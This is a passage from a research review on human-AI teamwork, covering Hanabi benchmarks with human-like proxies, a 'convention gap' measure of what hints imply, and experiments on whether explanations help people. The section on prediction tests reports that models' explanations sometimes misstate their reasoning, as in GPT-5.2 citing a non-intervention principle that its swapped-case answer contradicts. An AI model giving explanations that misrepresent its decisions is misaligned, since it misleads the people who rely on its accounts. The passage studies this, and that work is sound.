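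Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) added a human partner to the comparison in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. They had 94 people play two games each with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. They expected people to rate the three partners in that order, and found that their new questionnaires could distinguish better partners from worse ones. But participants learned whether their partner was human just before they answered, so the label could account for some of a human partner's advantage.

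### Building a standard human-like partner

Researchers had often used private human proxies that nobody else could test against. For the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues built four proxies, two each for two-player and three-player games. Other researchers can play 1,000 games with them online but can't download them, which makes it harder to tailor an agent to the test.

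The proxies began as clones of people's play in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games. The clones were fragile. In games with their own copies, the two-player clones scored zero 11% to 18% of the time and the three-player clones 66% to 76%. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore continued training them in self-play to minimize

(1 − λ) × L + λ × KL(clone ‖ proxy)

where L falls as the team's score improves, and the KL divergence grows as the proxy's choice of moves drifts from the clone's. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3. After this training, the proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games. They averaged about 23 points with two players and 21 with three. The people in the data averaged about 23 in both, although the data contained no games with a score of zero, so that average may be flattering.

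The researchers checked in several ways that the proxies still played like people:

- On games kept out of training, the two-player proxies' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time. The clones had managed 66% and 71%.
- The proxies usually played well with the clones, though some games collapsed.
- When a hint token was available, the two-player proxies gave a hint on 45% and 48% of turns, compared with 47% for people. They also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.
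- Agents trained from the same clones without the KL penalty played poorly with the proxies, so the penalty had preserved something that mattered.

None of these checks involved a live person playing with a proxy. Dizdarević and colleagues call such a test the ultimate validation and leave it to future work. The data came from games in which both players were human and used the same family of conventions, known on the site as the H-group conventions, so the checks reveal little about how people would respond to a partner who keeps misreading them. A high score with the proxies also shows that an agent suits players from this community, who may play quite differently from members of a board game club.

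### Predicting people and playing with them

In the challenge, an agent plays with the proxies, and a team that loses all its lives scores zero. The agent can also try to predict people's moves in games it hasn't seen. Its loss on these predictions is lower when it gave a higher probability to the move the person made.

| Agent | Two players: average score | Two players: loss | Three players: average score | Three players: loss |
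|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 1.33 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Trained with a clone as partner | 19.41 | 10.82 | 11.89 | 29.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 3.52 | 11.55 | 5.97 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 7.81 | 12.87 | 6.40 |
| Clone improved by self-play | 12.76 | 0.96 | 14.03 | 0.80 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 | 6.34 | 8.60 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0.86 | 3.31 | 0.70 |
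| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 0.54 | 20.86 | 0.62 |

The clones in this table learned from a small set of games that the challenge makes public. Off-belief learning used no human games but came first in two-player games.

Apart from the proxies, the two-player clone predicted people's moves best but was the worst partner. The agent trained with a clone as its partner was nearly the reverse. Its first choice matched people's moves only about 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the clone, but the agent scored over 17 points more.

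A few bad moves can ruin a game of Hanabi. Each player has about 33 turns in a typical two-player game. If an agent plays sensibly on 90% of its turns but loses a life on each of the others, it will lose all three lives in about 65% of games, even with a perfect partner. The same agent would score well on a prediction test, because each mistake counts only once.

The clone also faces different positions in play than in the prediction test, where every position comes from a game between people. In play, its first odd move creates a position that people rarely reach, so it has little to imitate and its next move is likely to be worse. The same could happen to a person who learns to predict an agent from recordings of it playing with its own copy. They might predict its moves well in the recordings but badly in the situations that arise once they join the team.

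The opposite result, good play with poor prediction, is less informative. The loss appears to be calculated from each agent's own preferences among moves, so it measures whether the agent would do what the person did. An agent could correctly predict a person's move and still choose a different one, so the off-belief agent's loss of 1.33 doesn't show that it would be bad at predicting people if that were its task.

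### Describing the conventions to a language model

Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, with two different prompts. One described only the current state of the game, and the other added a description of the H-group conventions. The second prompt reverses the usual test because it explains the human-like partner to the AI system.

| Players | Average without the description | Average with it | Median without, with |
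|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.43 | 9.91 | 0, 0 |
| Three | 14.38 | 14.62 | 18, 18 |

These scores come from 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other agents. With two players, the gain of 4.5 points is probably real. If the games that didn't end in zero scored about 20, and each average covers 100 games, the difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The gain of 0.24 with three players could easily be due to chance.

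It isn't clear why the description helped only with two players. DeepSeek-R1 had more room to improve in the two-player game, but its three-player score was also well below the proxies' own. The three-player game wasn't simply easier either, since most of the other agents did no better in it.

Even with the description, at least half of the two-player games scored zero, and the average score was less than half that of off-belief learning. A written description of the conventions evidently wasn't enough for DeepSeek-R1 to apply them reliably. The comparison also didn't include a prompt with irrelevant text of the same length, or one with general advice about Hanabi, so some of the gain may have come from better strategy rather than from understanding the partner's hints.

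The challenge, also known as AH2AC2, has a public leaderboard, so newer agents may have beaten these 2025 results. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested more language models, but without human-like partners. Its 17 models played in teams of two to five, mostly with copies of themselves. The best averaged 15 to 18 points, while experienced people score roughly 18 to 23. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do at the end of 2026.

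DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in this study's two-player games, far more than in the challenge. These teams also kept their points when they lost all their lives, so unfamiliar conventions don't explain the whole difference.

Ramesh and colleagues compared a minimal prompt with a richer one that included what each player could deduce from earlier hints, general strategy advice and an instruction to work through the probabilities. The richer prompt raised scores by about 2.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini, which reason at length before answering, but by only 0.6 for o4-mini. Nearly all the models without such reasoning scored worse with the richer prompt, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost about 4 points. The same information can evidently help some players and hinder others, much as explanations did with novices and experts in Minecraft.

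Scores also fell when models had to record their own deductions from turn to turn instead of receiving them from the software, by about 1.2 points for o3 and about 3.7 for o4-mini. Training had a larger effect than any prompt. Qwen3-4B, a small model, gained 7.5 points after reinforcement learning on moves that another model had rated.

In one test, Ramesh and colleagues put a single Grok-3-mini player on teams of o4-mini players. Teams made up only of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. By contrast, the scores of agents trained by self-play collapse in cross-play. The two models had never trained together on Hanabi, so they could not have developed a private code, and both could draw on what people have written about the game. One pair of models is weak evidence, though, and in the basket game different language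 models did much worse together than with copies of themselves.

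## Measuring what a Hanabi hint conveys beyond its words

As in Overcooked, two Hanabi teams can earn the same score in different ways. One pair gives several hints about a card and plays it only when its holder knows it fits. The other plays cards after a single hint, because each player trusts the other to hint at cards that are ready to play. The final score doesn't measure how much more the second pair got out of each hint.

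A hint's literal meaning is which of a player's cards have the named colour or number. Its implied meaning is what the player can infer from the partner's choice of that hint over others. Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba (2017), in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, describe a case where the two conflict. A player holds four red cards, none of them playable. A hint about red rules out many possibilities, but a person who gets it will probably conclude that one of the red cards is ready to play. Hints are scarce, which encourages such inferences; Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 in a game.

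Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a way to detect this extra information in records of games. For each card that somebody played, they calculate its literal risk, which is the chance that the card would fail given only the literal hints and the cards the player could see. A card fails if it doesn't fit on any stack, and the team then loses a life. The convention gap is the average literal risk minus the share of cards that did fail:

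gap = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

Here N is the number of plays, pᵢ is the literal risk of play i, and yᵢ is 1 if the card failed and 0 if it didn't. A positive gap means cards failed less often than the literal information predicts.

### Calculating the literal risk

In the paper's example, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and that its number is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card can be played only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. The player counts the unseen copies of each possible card. The deck has two copies of every 2, 3 and 4 and one of every 5. The partner's hand and the discard pile show one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3, and the blue stack contains a 2 and another 3.

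| Possible card | Unseen copies | Would it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Of the 8 unseen copies, 3 would fit, so the literal risk is 5/8, or 62.5%. If people played 100 cards like this one and only 20 failed, the gap for those plays would be 42.5 percentage points.

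The player's other cards can change the calculation. If hints had already identified another card in the hand as the last unseen red 2, this card couldn't be it, and the risk would rise to 5/7. Fukushima and colleagues' software therefore counts every way the unseen cards could fill the whole hand without contradicting any hint. Looking at each card separately would have overstated the gap for human pairs by 2 points.

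### Why the gap is zero without extra information

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

1. The shuffle is fair, so every order of the deck is equally likely.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal results, such as which cards a hint points to.
3. The player acts only on what the game has shown, meaning the visible cards, the hints and everyone's moves.

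A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour satisfies the condition on partners. The chance that this partner says "red" depends only on how many of the player's cards are red, which the player learns from the hint itself.

The gap must be zero because, just before a play, all the shuffles consistent with what the player has seen are equally likely. A fair shuffle makes them equally likely at the start. The partner would have been equally likely to make the same choices under each of them, and so would the player, who would have seen the same things. By Bayes' rule, these shuffles therefore remain equally likely. The literal risk is the share of them in which the card fails, so it is also the true chance of failure. Over many games, the predicted and actual failure rates must then agree.

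The chance of failure is lower if the partner prefers to hint at playable cards. Suppose the partner in the example is three times as likely to give these hints when the card would fit. The three copies that fit then count as nine, and the chance of failure falls from 5/8 to 5/14, or about 36%. The literal risk is still 62.5% because it leaves out how the speaker chooses messages. The neuralese translator's definition of meaning includes this. Over many such plays, the failure rate would be about 27 points below the literal risk.

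Even a partner who chooses at random among the legal hints slightly violates the condition on partners, because the rules forbid a hint that matches no card, so the number of legal hints depends on the player's hand. In simulations, such partners produced gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 points. With partners built to meet all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points over about 2 million plays.

### Human pairs, mixed pairs and AI pairs

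For human pairs, Fukushima and colleagues used 425 recent games from hanab.live, the site whose records Dizdarević and colleagues used for their proxies. They removed games and accounts that appeared to involve bots. The games between people and AI came from an experiment by Eger and colleagues, and the games between AI pairs were simulated using seven rule-based agents.

| Who played the cards | Plays | Average literal risk | Failed | Gap (points) | Plays with no literal risk |
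|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 | 42% |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 | 35% |
| AI agents with AI partners | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 | 82% |

People in human pairs made many plays that looked risky on the literal information, yet they rarely lost a life. They failed at about a sixth of the predicted rate. The sample included only completed games, which could favour pairs that played well, but the gap was slightly larger, at +28.5 points, in the games that players abandoned.

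The AI result is less informative than one might expect from 62,479 plays. Four of the seven agents played only cards that were certain to fit. Their literal risk and failure rate were both zero, so their gap had to be zero whatever their partners' hints conveyed, which Fukushima and colleagues call a pinned zero. Almost all of the small negative gap came from a deliberately reckless agent called Flawed, and without its plays the gap was +0.06. The seven agents are also much simpler than the learned agents in most other Hanabi research.

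The 10-point difference between the two human groups can't be attributed to having an AI partner. Players on hanab.live can draw on a published system of conventions, and the participants in Eger and colleagues' experiment were different people playing on a different site.

A larger gap can also come with a lower score. Under the standard rules, where a team that loses its third life scores zero, mixed pairs averaged 7.2 and AI pairs 10.7, although the mixed pairs had by far the larger gap. When teams kept their points, mixed pairs averaged 12.1 and AI pairs 11.7. People in the mixed pairs took risks that the rule-based agents mostly avoided, and the risks that went wrong greatly lowered their average score under the standard rules.

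### Three partners with different hinting rules

The comparison among AI partners in Eger and colleagues' experiment is more useful because the software assigned partners at random. The three agents, Outer, Intentional and Full, all play a card they can identify as playable and otherwise consider giving a hint. They differ in how they choose and interpret hints.

Outer looks for a playable card in the person's hand and names its colour or number, if it hasn't done so already. If it can't, it gives any hint that adds information, which may point to a card the person shouldn't play yet.

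Intentional first sets a goal for each of the person's cards, which is to play, discard, possibly discard or keep it. It then simulates every legal hint and predicts the response by assuming that people play a card the hint points to if it could be playable, and otherwise discard it if it could be expendable. The agent rejects any hint that would lead to a move against these goals. Each remaining hint scores 3 points for each useful play, 2 for discarding a useless card and 1 for discarding a card with a spare copy.

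Suppose a person who has had no hints holds a playable blue 2 and an unplayable red 2. A hint about 2s could lead them to play the red one, so Intentional rejects it. If the blue 2 is their only blue card, a hint about blue is safe and earns 3 points. Eger and colleagues based this design on two of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, that speakers should be relevant and avoid ambiguity.

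Full chooses hints in the same way and also applies the prediction rule to the hints it receives. If a person points to a card that could be playable, Full plays it. In simulated games, Full averaged 17.1 points when paired with a copy of itself but only 6.9 with Outer, whose less purposeful hints it treated as instructions.

Eger and colleagues had 224 people, recruited mostly through board game forums, play 1,211 games. In their first game, people scored significantly higher with Intentional than with Outer. Full's advantage over Outer was a trend at first (p = 0.07) but became clear over all the games. People's scores with Full rose slightly as they gained experience, while their scores with Outer fell. Eger and colleagues suggest that people came to expect purposeful hints and then misread Outer's hints.

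Fukushima and colleagues analysed a later version of the records, with 2,040 games by 228 people. The table's last column shows how often the card with the lowest literal risk in the same hand would have failed.

| AI partner | Average literal risk of the cards people played | Failed | Gap (points) | Lowest-risk card would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 22.5% |
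| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 23.0% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 35.8% |

People took about the same literal risk with each partner, but their plays failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. Outer's hints contained at least as much literal information as the other agents' hints. On average, they ruled out 39% of the remaining possibilities for the person's hand, compared with about 36% for each of the others. But only 44% of the cards they pointed to were playable, compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional. When a person played a card straight after a hint, the play failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% of the time with either of the others.

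Two people made 53% of the human plays, while the median participant played two games. The main result doesn't depend on those two people, since the overall gap was +16.8 points without them and +14.6 with every participant weighted equally. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full than with Outer. But the order of Full and Intentional changed with the weighting, so the data don't show which conveyed more.

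A smaller problem is that participants' first games used one of five preset decks instead of a fresh shuffle, so the proof doesn't strictly cover those games. Leaving them out barely changed the overall gap, which became +16.7.

People may also see a partner that uses implied meaning as more human. Fukushima and colleagues cite an experiment by Liang and colleagues (2019) in which 41% of participants took such an agent for a person, compared with 24% for a baseline agent that chose hints by a measure of uncertainty. People could make this judgment about the partner's style without reading the hints correctly.

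### How people chose their cards

If the shuffle was fair and the player had no outside source, a gap proves that the partner's choices carried extra information, but not that the player understood it. In the terms that Fukushima and colleagues take from Lowe and colleagues (2019), the gap is evidence only of signalling, where messages depend on what the sender knows, and not of listening, where messages change what the receiver does.

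A player who understands nothing can still have a large gap. In one simulation, a program that always played the card its partner had pointed to had a gap of +15.5 points. This fixed rule worked because the partner habitually hinted at playable cards.

Some separate evidence suggests that people used the hints. In human pairs, the cards people played had a higher average literal risk than the safest-looking cards in their hands (31.4% compared with 27.1%) but failed much less often (5.3% compared with 15.6%), so the players were using something better than the literal odds. They were also not just playing the last card a hint had pointed to, because that card would have failed 26.7% of the time.

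With Full and Intentional, people also did better than they would have by choosing the safest-looking card. With Outer, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

With literal risk and several other features held constant, each extra turn since a card's last hint also reduced the odds of a person playing it, by about 23% in human pairs and 32% with AI partners. This fits a convention that a fresh hint means "play this now", but it also fits a habit of acting on whatever is most recent, which wouldn't require any agreement between the players.

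Results for cards that no hint had pointed to differed widely between human and AI partners. In human pairs, these cards had a literal risk of 68.5% but failed only 22.3% of the time, a gap of +46 points. They made up just 5% of plays, so most of the overall gap came from cards with a single hint. With AI partners, cards without a hint had a literal risk of 72.2% and failed 84.3% of the time, a gap of −12 points. This is probably because a partner who points to playable cards leaves unplayable ones unmentioned, so an unmentioned card is more likely to fail than its literal risk suggests. If so, the AI partners' silence conveyed information that people who played these cards did not benefit from.

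The records from hanab.live also can't rule out outside sources of information, such as chat between the players, the time a partner took to choose a hint, or a deck that somebody had seen before. A gap caused by any of these would not be evidence about the hints.

### Off-belief agents and misleading zeros

Fukushima and colleagues also measured the gap for agents trained by off-belief learning, in which agents at each level interpret hints as if an agent at the level below had given them. For each level, they ran 1,000 games in which the agent played with a copy of itself.

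| Level | Average literal risk | Failed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The higher levels played cards that were riskier judging by the hints' literal content alone, yet their plays failed less often than level 1's. This is expected if each level reads more into its partner's choices than the level below. The small gap at level 1 is also unsurprising, because a level-1 agent takes hints literally but still has reason to give useful ones, so its choices can depend on which cards are playable. The evidence comes from only one trained agent per level, and the theory of off-belief learning doesn't itself predict that the gap must rise with level.

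When a level-1 agent played with a level-5 partner, the overall gap on its own plays was only +0.1 points. The gap was −19.5 for cards without a hint, +2.5 for cards with one hint and +0.3 for cards with more, and these nearly cancelled out. An overall gap near zero therefore doesn't prove that the partner conveyed nothing beyond the literal content of its hints.

A gap fixed at zero can also hide what hints conveyed. Intentional and Outer almost never played a card with any literal risk, so their own gaps were zero with human partners. Full took risks on the hints people gave it and had a gap of +16.9 points. People may have put just as much implied meaning into their hints to Intentional, but it played too cautiously for the gap to show this. Caution also kept Intentional from losing lives, whereas 15.4% of Full's cards failed, so a larger gap doesn't mean better play.

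### A proposed test of an explanation

The gap could help test an explanation of an agent's hinting rules, although Fukushima and colleagues didn't try this. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) describes the closest existing experiment. People coordinated better with Hanabi agents when they knew the instruction used to train the agents, but the experiment didn't measure the gap.

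In the proposed experiment, people would play with Intentional, and a random half would first read a short explanation. The explanation could be that the agent points only to cards the person is meant to act on, and that the person should play such a card if it might fit. Another group could read general Hanabi advice of the same length, since better strategy alone might reduce failures. The agent would follow the same rules with everyone.

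A good explanation wouldn't always increase the gap. In the table below, the rows without an explanation come from the recorded games, and the other two are invented.

| Partner and explanation | Average literal risk | Failed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional, none | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Intentional, "play what it points to" | 42% | 8% | +34 |
| Outer, none | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
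| Outer, "its hints aren't instructions" | 5% | 4% | +1 |

Both explanations in the table help. With Intentional, people learn to trust the hints and take more literal risk with fewer failures. With Outer, they learn to wait until they know more, so the gap almost disappears. Researchers would therefore have to report the literal risk and the failure rate along with the gap. They would also have to report the score, because a player who waits too long loses few lives but may finish with few cards on the stacks.

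Another complication in live games is that an agent's hints depend on earlier play, so people who play differently after reading the explanation will also receive different hints. Researchers could avoid this by stopping recorded games just before a play and asking people with and without the explanation which card they would choose. Everyone would see the same cards and hints, so any systematic difference between the groups in how often their chosen cards failed would have to come from how they interpreted what they saw.

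## From a team's score to a claim about understanding

In the experiment proposed for Hanabi, one group would read an explanation of the agent and another general advice of the same length. Few real experiments include this kind of comparison, so it is hard to tell why a team's score rose or stayed flat.

The table compares the main cases. The human side of the team was not always a live person, and people could often score well without using the explanation.

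| Case | Human side | What the explanation covered | Did the task need it? | Separate belief test? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and birds, Andreas and colleagues | Fitted model and existing descriptions | An agent's messages | Yes | No, the score is itself a belief test | Accuracy rose |
| Driving, Andreas and colleagues | Replayed trace | A person's messages, for the agent | Barely | Yes | Beliefs improved, completion rate hardly moved |
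| Puzzle moves, Poelitz and colleagues | Live people judging recorded moves | Which piece the Worker placed | Yes | Yes, but no team score | People accepted fewer wrong moves |
| Plates of food, Buçinca and colleagues | Live people | Why the AI recommended an answer | No | Yes, in another experiment | Accuracy rose 6 points |
| Quizbowl, Feng and Boyd-Graber | Live people | Why the program suggested an answer | No | No | Accuracy rose and players buzzed earlier |
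| Minecraft, Paleja and colleagues | Live people | The agent's current job or its full decision rules | No | Yes, with other people | Novices sped up with the short version, experts slowed down |
| Overcooked messages, Fernandes and Sardinha | Live people | The agent's current sub-task | No | No | No significant change in score |
| Overcooked arrows, Wang and colleagues | Live people | The agent's next three moves | Where paths crossed | No | Scores rose in four kitchens of five |
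| Overcooked intentions, Le Guillou and colleagues | Live people | The agent's goals and movements | No | No | Trust rose, the score didn't |
| Tool delivery, Amitai and colleagues | Live people | Which stations the agent still considered | Barely | No | Comments changed, the score didn't |
| Hanabi conventions, Dizdarević and colleagues | Fitted model | The human-like partner's conventions, for a language model | Yes | No | Two-player scores rose, three-player scores didn't |

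No case combines a live person, a task that needs the explanation, a team score and a separate belief test. The driving game, Minecraft and the plates of food do allow some comparison between belief and performance. In each, the two measures ranked the translations or explanations differently, though with the plates this happened only when the AI was wrong. Three cases are too few to show how common such differences are, and in Minecraft and the plates of food, different people took the two tests.

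### Failures and controls

A score can rise without understanding or stay flat despite it. Each of these failures has a control that would expose it.

| What went wrong | Control | Result that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The score rose because the explanation contained the answer | The bare answer without reasons | People do as well with the bare answer |
| The score rose because people accepted more of the AI's output | A placebo explanation of equal length | People do as well with the placebo |
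| The score rose because the explanation taught people about the task, not the agent | An explanation of a different agent | People do as well with the other agent's explanation |
| The score rose because a false belief happened to pay | A change of goal or partner after learning | The advantage disappears or reverses |
| The score stayed flat because reading took too much attention | A prediction test on new situations, after play | People with the explanation predict better |
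| The score stayed flat because each player could work alone | A new goal that requires cooperation | An advantage appears |
| The score stayed flat because people already knew enough | A prediction test for people without the explanation, or a less familiar partner | They already predict well, or an advantage appears with the new partner |

The nutrition study could attribute only 6 of the 28 points gained to the explanations because it included a group that saw the AI's answers without them. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) also tested people after taking the AI away. Participants did three tasks and had the AI's help only in the second. Some groups saw just the AI's predictions, and others also saw explanations. Every group did better in the second task, and predictions alone helped as much as predictions with explanations. In the third task, people did no better than in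 the first, so they had apparently used the AI's answers without learning much from them.

It is hard to know what people did with an explanation without a comparison group that saw only the AI's answer. Feng and Boyd-Graber acknowledge that they can't tell how much of a player's improvement came from using the aid on the screen, and suggest tracking players' eyes. Eye tracking would show whether players looked at the evidence, but not whether they understood it.

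### Placebo explanations

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from a study of people waiting to use a library copier, recounted in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019). A researcher asked to go first. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

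Eiband and colleagues tried the same thing with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for a fictional mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations. Ten got real ones, which described the calculation and how certain the system was, and ten got placebos, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm takes them into account. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). If the effect is real, though, a placebo would raise a team's score whenever the recommendation was good, because it would make people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong.

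*AI enhances our performance* (2023) reports that people performed better and responded faster when they thought an AI was helping them, although the AI was fake and the researchers had told them to expect it to do badly. A group shown an explanation might similarly try harder because they believe they are being helped.

How an explanation looks also affects what people think of the system. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) found that people given what it calls misaligned explanations detected misinformation no better than people given none. Yet they rated these explanations more useful than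 other participants rated two kinds that did help.

Two experiments covered earlier included placebos, though not under that name, and in both the content of the explanation made a difference. The random arrows in Overcooked took up as much of the screen as the real ones but didn't raise scores. In the pension study, people given empty explanations later made larger errors than people given informative ones.

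A placebo is especially useful in a timed game because it can separate the value of the information from the time it takes to read. In the invented Minecraft example, an expert looked at the decision trees 60 times, spending 4 seconds and saving 1 second each time, and finished 3 minutes late. If the expert looked equally often at a meaningless tree of the same size, the build would take 4 minutes longer than with no display. The real tree would therefore beat the placebo by a minute, even though it was worse than no display. To see this, a researcher needs groups with the real tree, the placebo and no display, and also needs to check that people look at the placebo as often as at the real tree.

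### Explanations of another agent, and other goals

An explanation may help because it contains information about the task that would be useful with almost any partner. A control group given an explanation of a different agent tests this. In the game with red and blue squares, this control would work well, because the other agent's dictionary could reverse every answer. It is less conclusive when the two agents behave alike, because an accurate explanation of one is then fairly accurate for the other. A wrong explanation can also hurt performance, so researchers still need a group with no explanation.

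Changing the goal can expose a false belief that happens to help the team, as relabelling the levers did in the shapes game. The results of changing the partner are harder to interpret. Knowing one agent's habits should stop helping when a partner with different habits replaces that agent. If the person's whole advantage carries over to the new partner, the explanation probably taught a better general strategy. None of the experiments in the table made either change to test what people had learned.

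### Prediction tests with language models

Researchers have recently put more work into prediction tests than into team play, partly because an AI system can replace the person making the predictions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A model answers that dolphins swim, with the explanation that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

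Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran such a test on 18 language models. A typical question described a patient and asked whether the patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without its explanation and then with it. The measure was the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

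gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or a third. All 18 models' explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%, but 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and said it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

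Mayne and colleagues also ran the different-agent control. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, for example a Claude 4.5 model's explanation in place of a GPT-5 model's. The predictors kept about nine tenths of the gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The researchers emphasize the difference, 1.7 to 4.3 points in every family of models, as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The similarity seems more important for the question of what a reader learns, because most of the benefit came from information that any of these models could have supplied, either because it was about the task or because the models decide in similar ways.

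The same control gave a larger difference in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). GPT-5-mini predicted how smaller models would answer a second question about a passage. Seeing Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning on the first question improved predictions of Llama 3's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so roughly three quarters of the benefit transferred. In one example, the reasoning stated that the passage didn't mention the office that the second question asked about, which practically gave GPT-5-mini the answer. A prediction test can therefore have the same problem as a team score.

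Fluent wording contributed little in this study. A fixed template naming the sentence that had most influenced the model improved predictions by 10 to 17 points. When GPT-4o-mini turned the selected evidence into a smoother sentence, the improvement was only about 2 points.

The results with people are much weaker. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain that could easily be chance with about 700 questions, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction after fixing on a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's answer. In the same study, explanations improved the predictions of two AI judges by about 15 and 30 points on average.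 On the questions that people answered, an AI judge agreed with the person only about 60% of the time. Results with AI predictors are therefore poor evidence of how much an explanation would help a human teammate.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a harder test, in which tools for reading activations didn't help. A claim that an edit would change a model's behaviour counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15 points. The false claims were plausible, because an investigating AI had considered each one worth testing. The null result held for all three families of predictor, even after another model adjusted the prompts and settings overnight.

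### What a prediction test misses

Prediction tests also need a baseline. In Buçinca and colleagues' version, participants saw how much fat each plate really contained before they predicted the AI's answer. The AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who always predicted that it would be right would have scored about 75% without using the explanations. Participants may have engaged with the explanations, but they scored only 64%.

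The test also changed how people behaved. Most participants in the prediction test preferred the explanation with similar plates, whereas those making their own decisions preferred the list of ingredients. The researchers then asked 11 people to think aloud while making decisions, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, like most people in the prediction test. Talking probably made them study the explanations more closely. If so, a belief test in the middle of a game could create the understanding it is meant to measure, which is a good reason to give it after the game.

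An ordinary team score can also understate an explanation's effect, because people pay little attention to explanations that confirm what they already think. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that attention depended on how surprising the AI's suggestion was, and argues that an explanation's content may matter only when the suggestion contradicts a person's first instinct. Suppose the two conflict in a fifth of cases, and the explanation improves accuracy by 10 points in those cases. The overall score would rise by only 2 points, which is too small for most experiments to detect. Researchers can look for the effect by recording people's first choices and separately analysing the cases where the AI disagreed with them.

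### How many people a test needs

A flat score may also mean that the experiment was too small. Researchers usually express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect. The number of people each group needs is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For d = 0.5, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.25 = 62.7, which rounds up to 63 people per group.

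Fernandes and Sardinha tested 14 people without explanations and 24 with explanations. They had aimed for about 30 people in total because the Minecraft study led them to expect large effects, but they observed a medium one (d = −0.51). With groups of 14 and 24, the chance of detecting an effect of that size is only about three in ten. An 80% chance would require an effect of about 0.94. Their data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4.

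The better-controlled experiments need still more people:

| Aim | People needed |
|---|---|
| Compare an explanation with none, d = 0.5 | 126 |
| Add a placebo group of the same size | 189 |
| Compare an explanation with a placebo when the difference is only d = 0.25 | 502 |
| Show that the effect differs by 0.5 between experts and novices | 504 |

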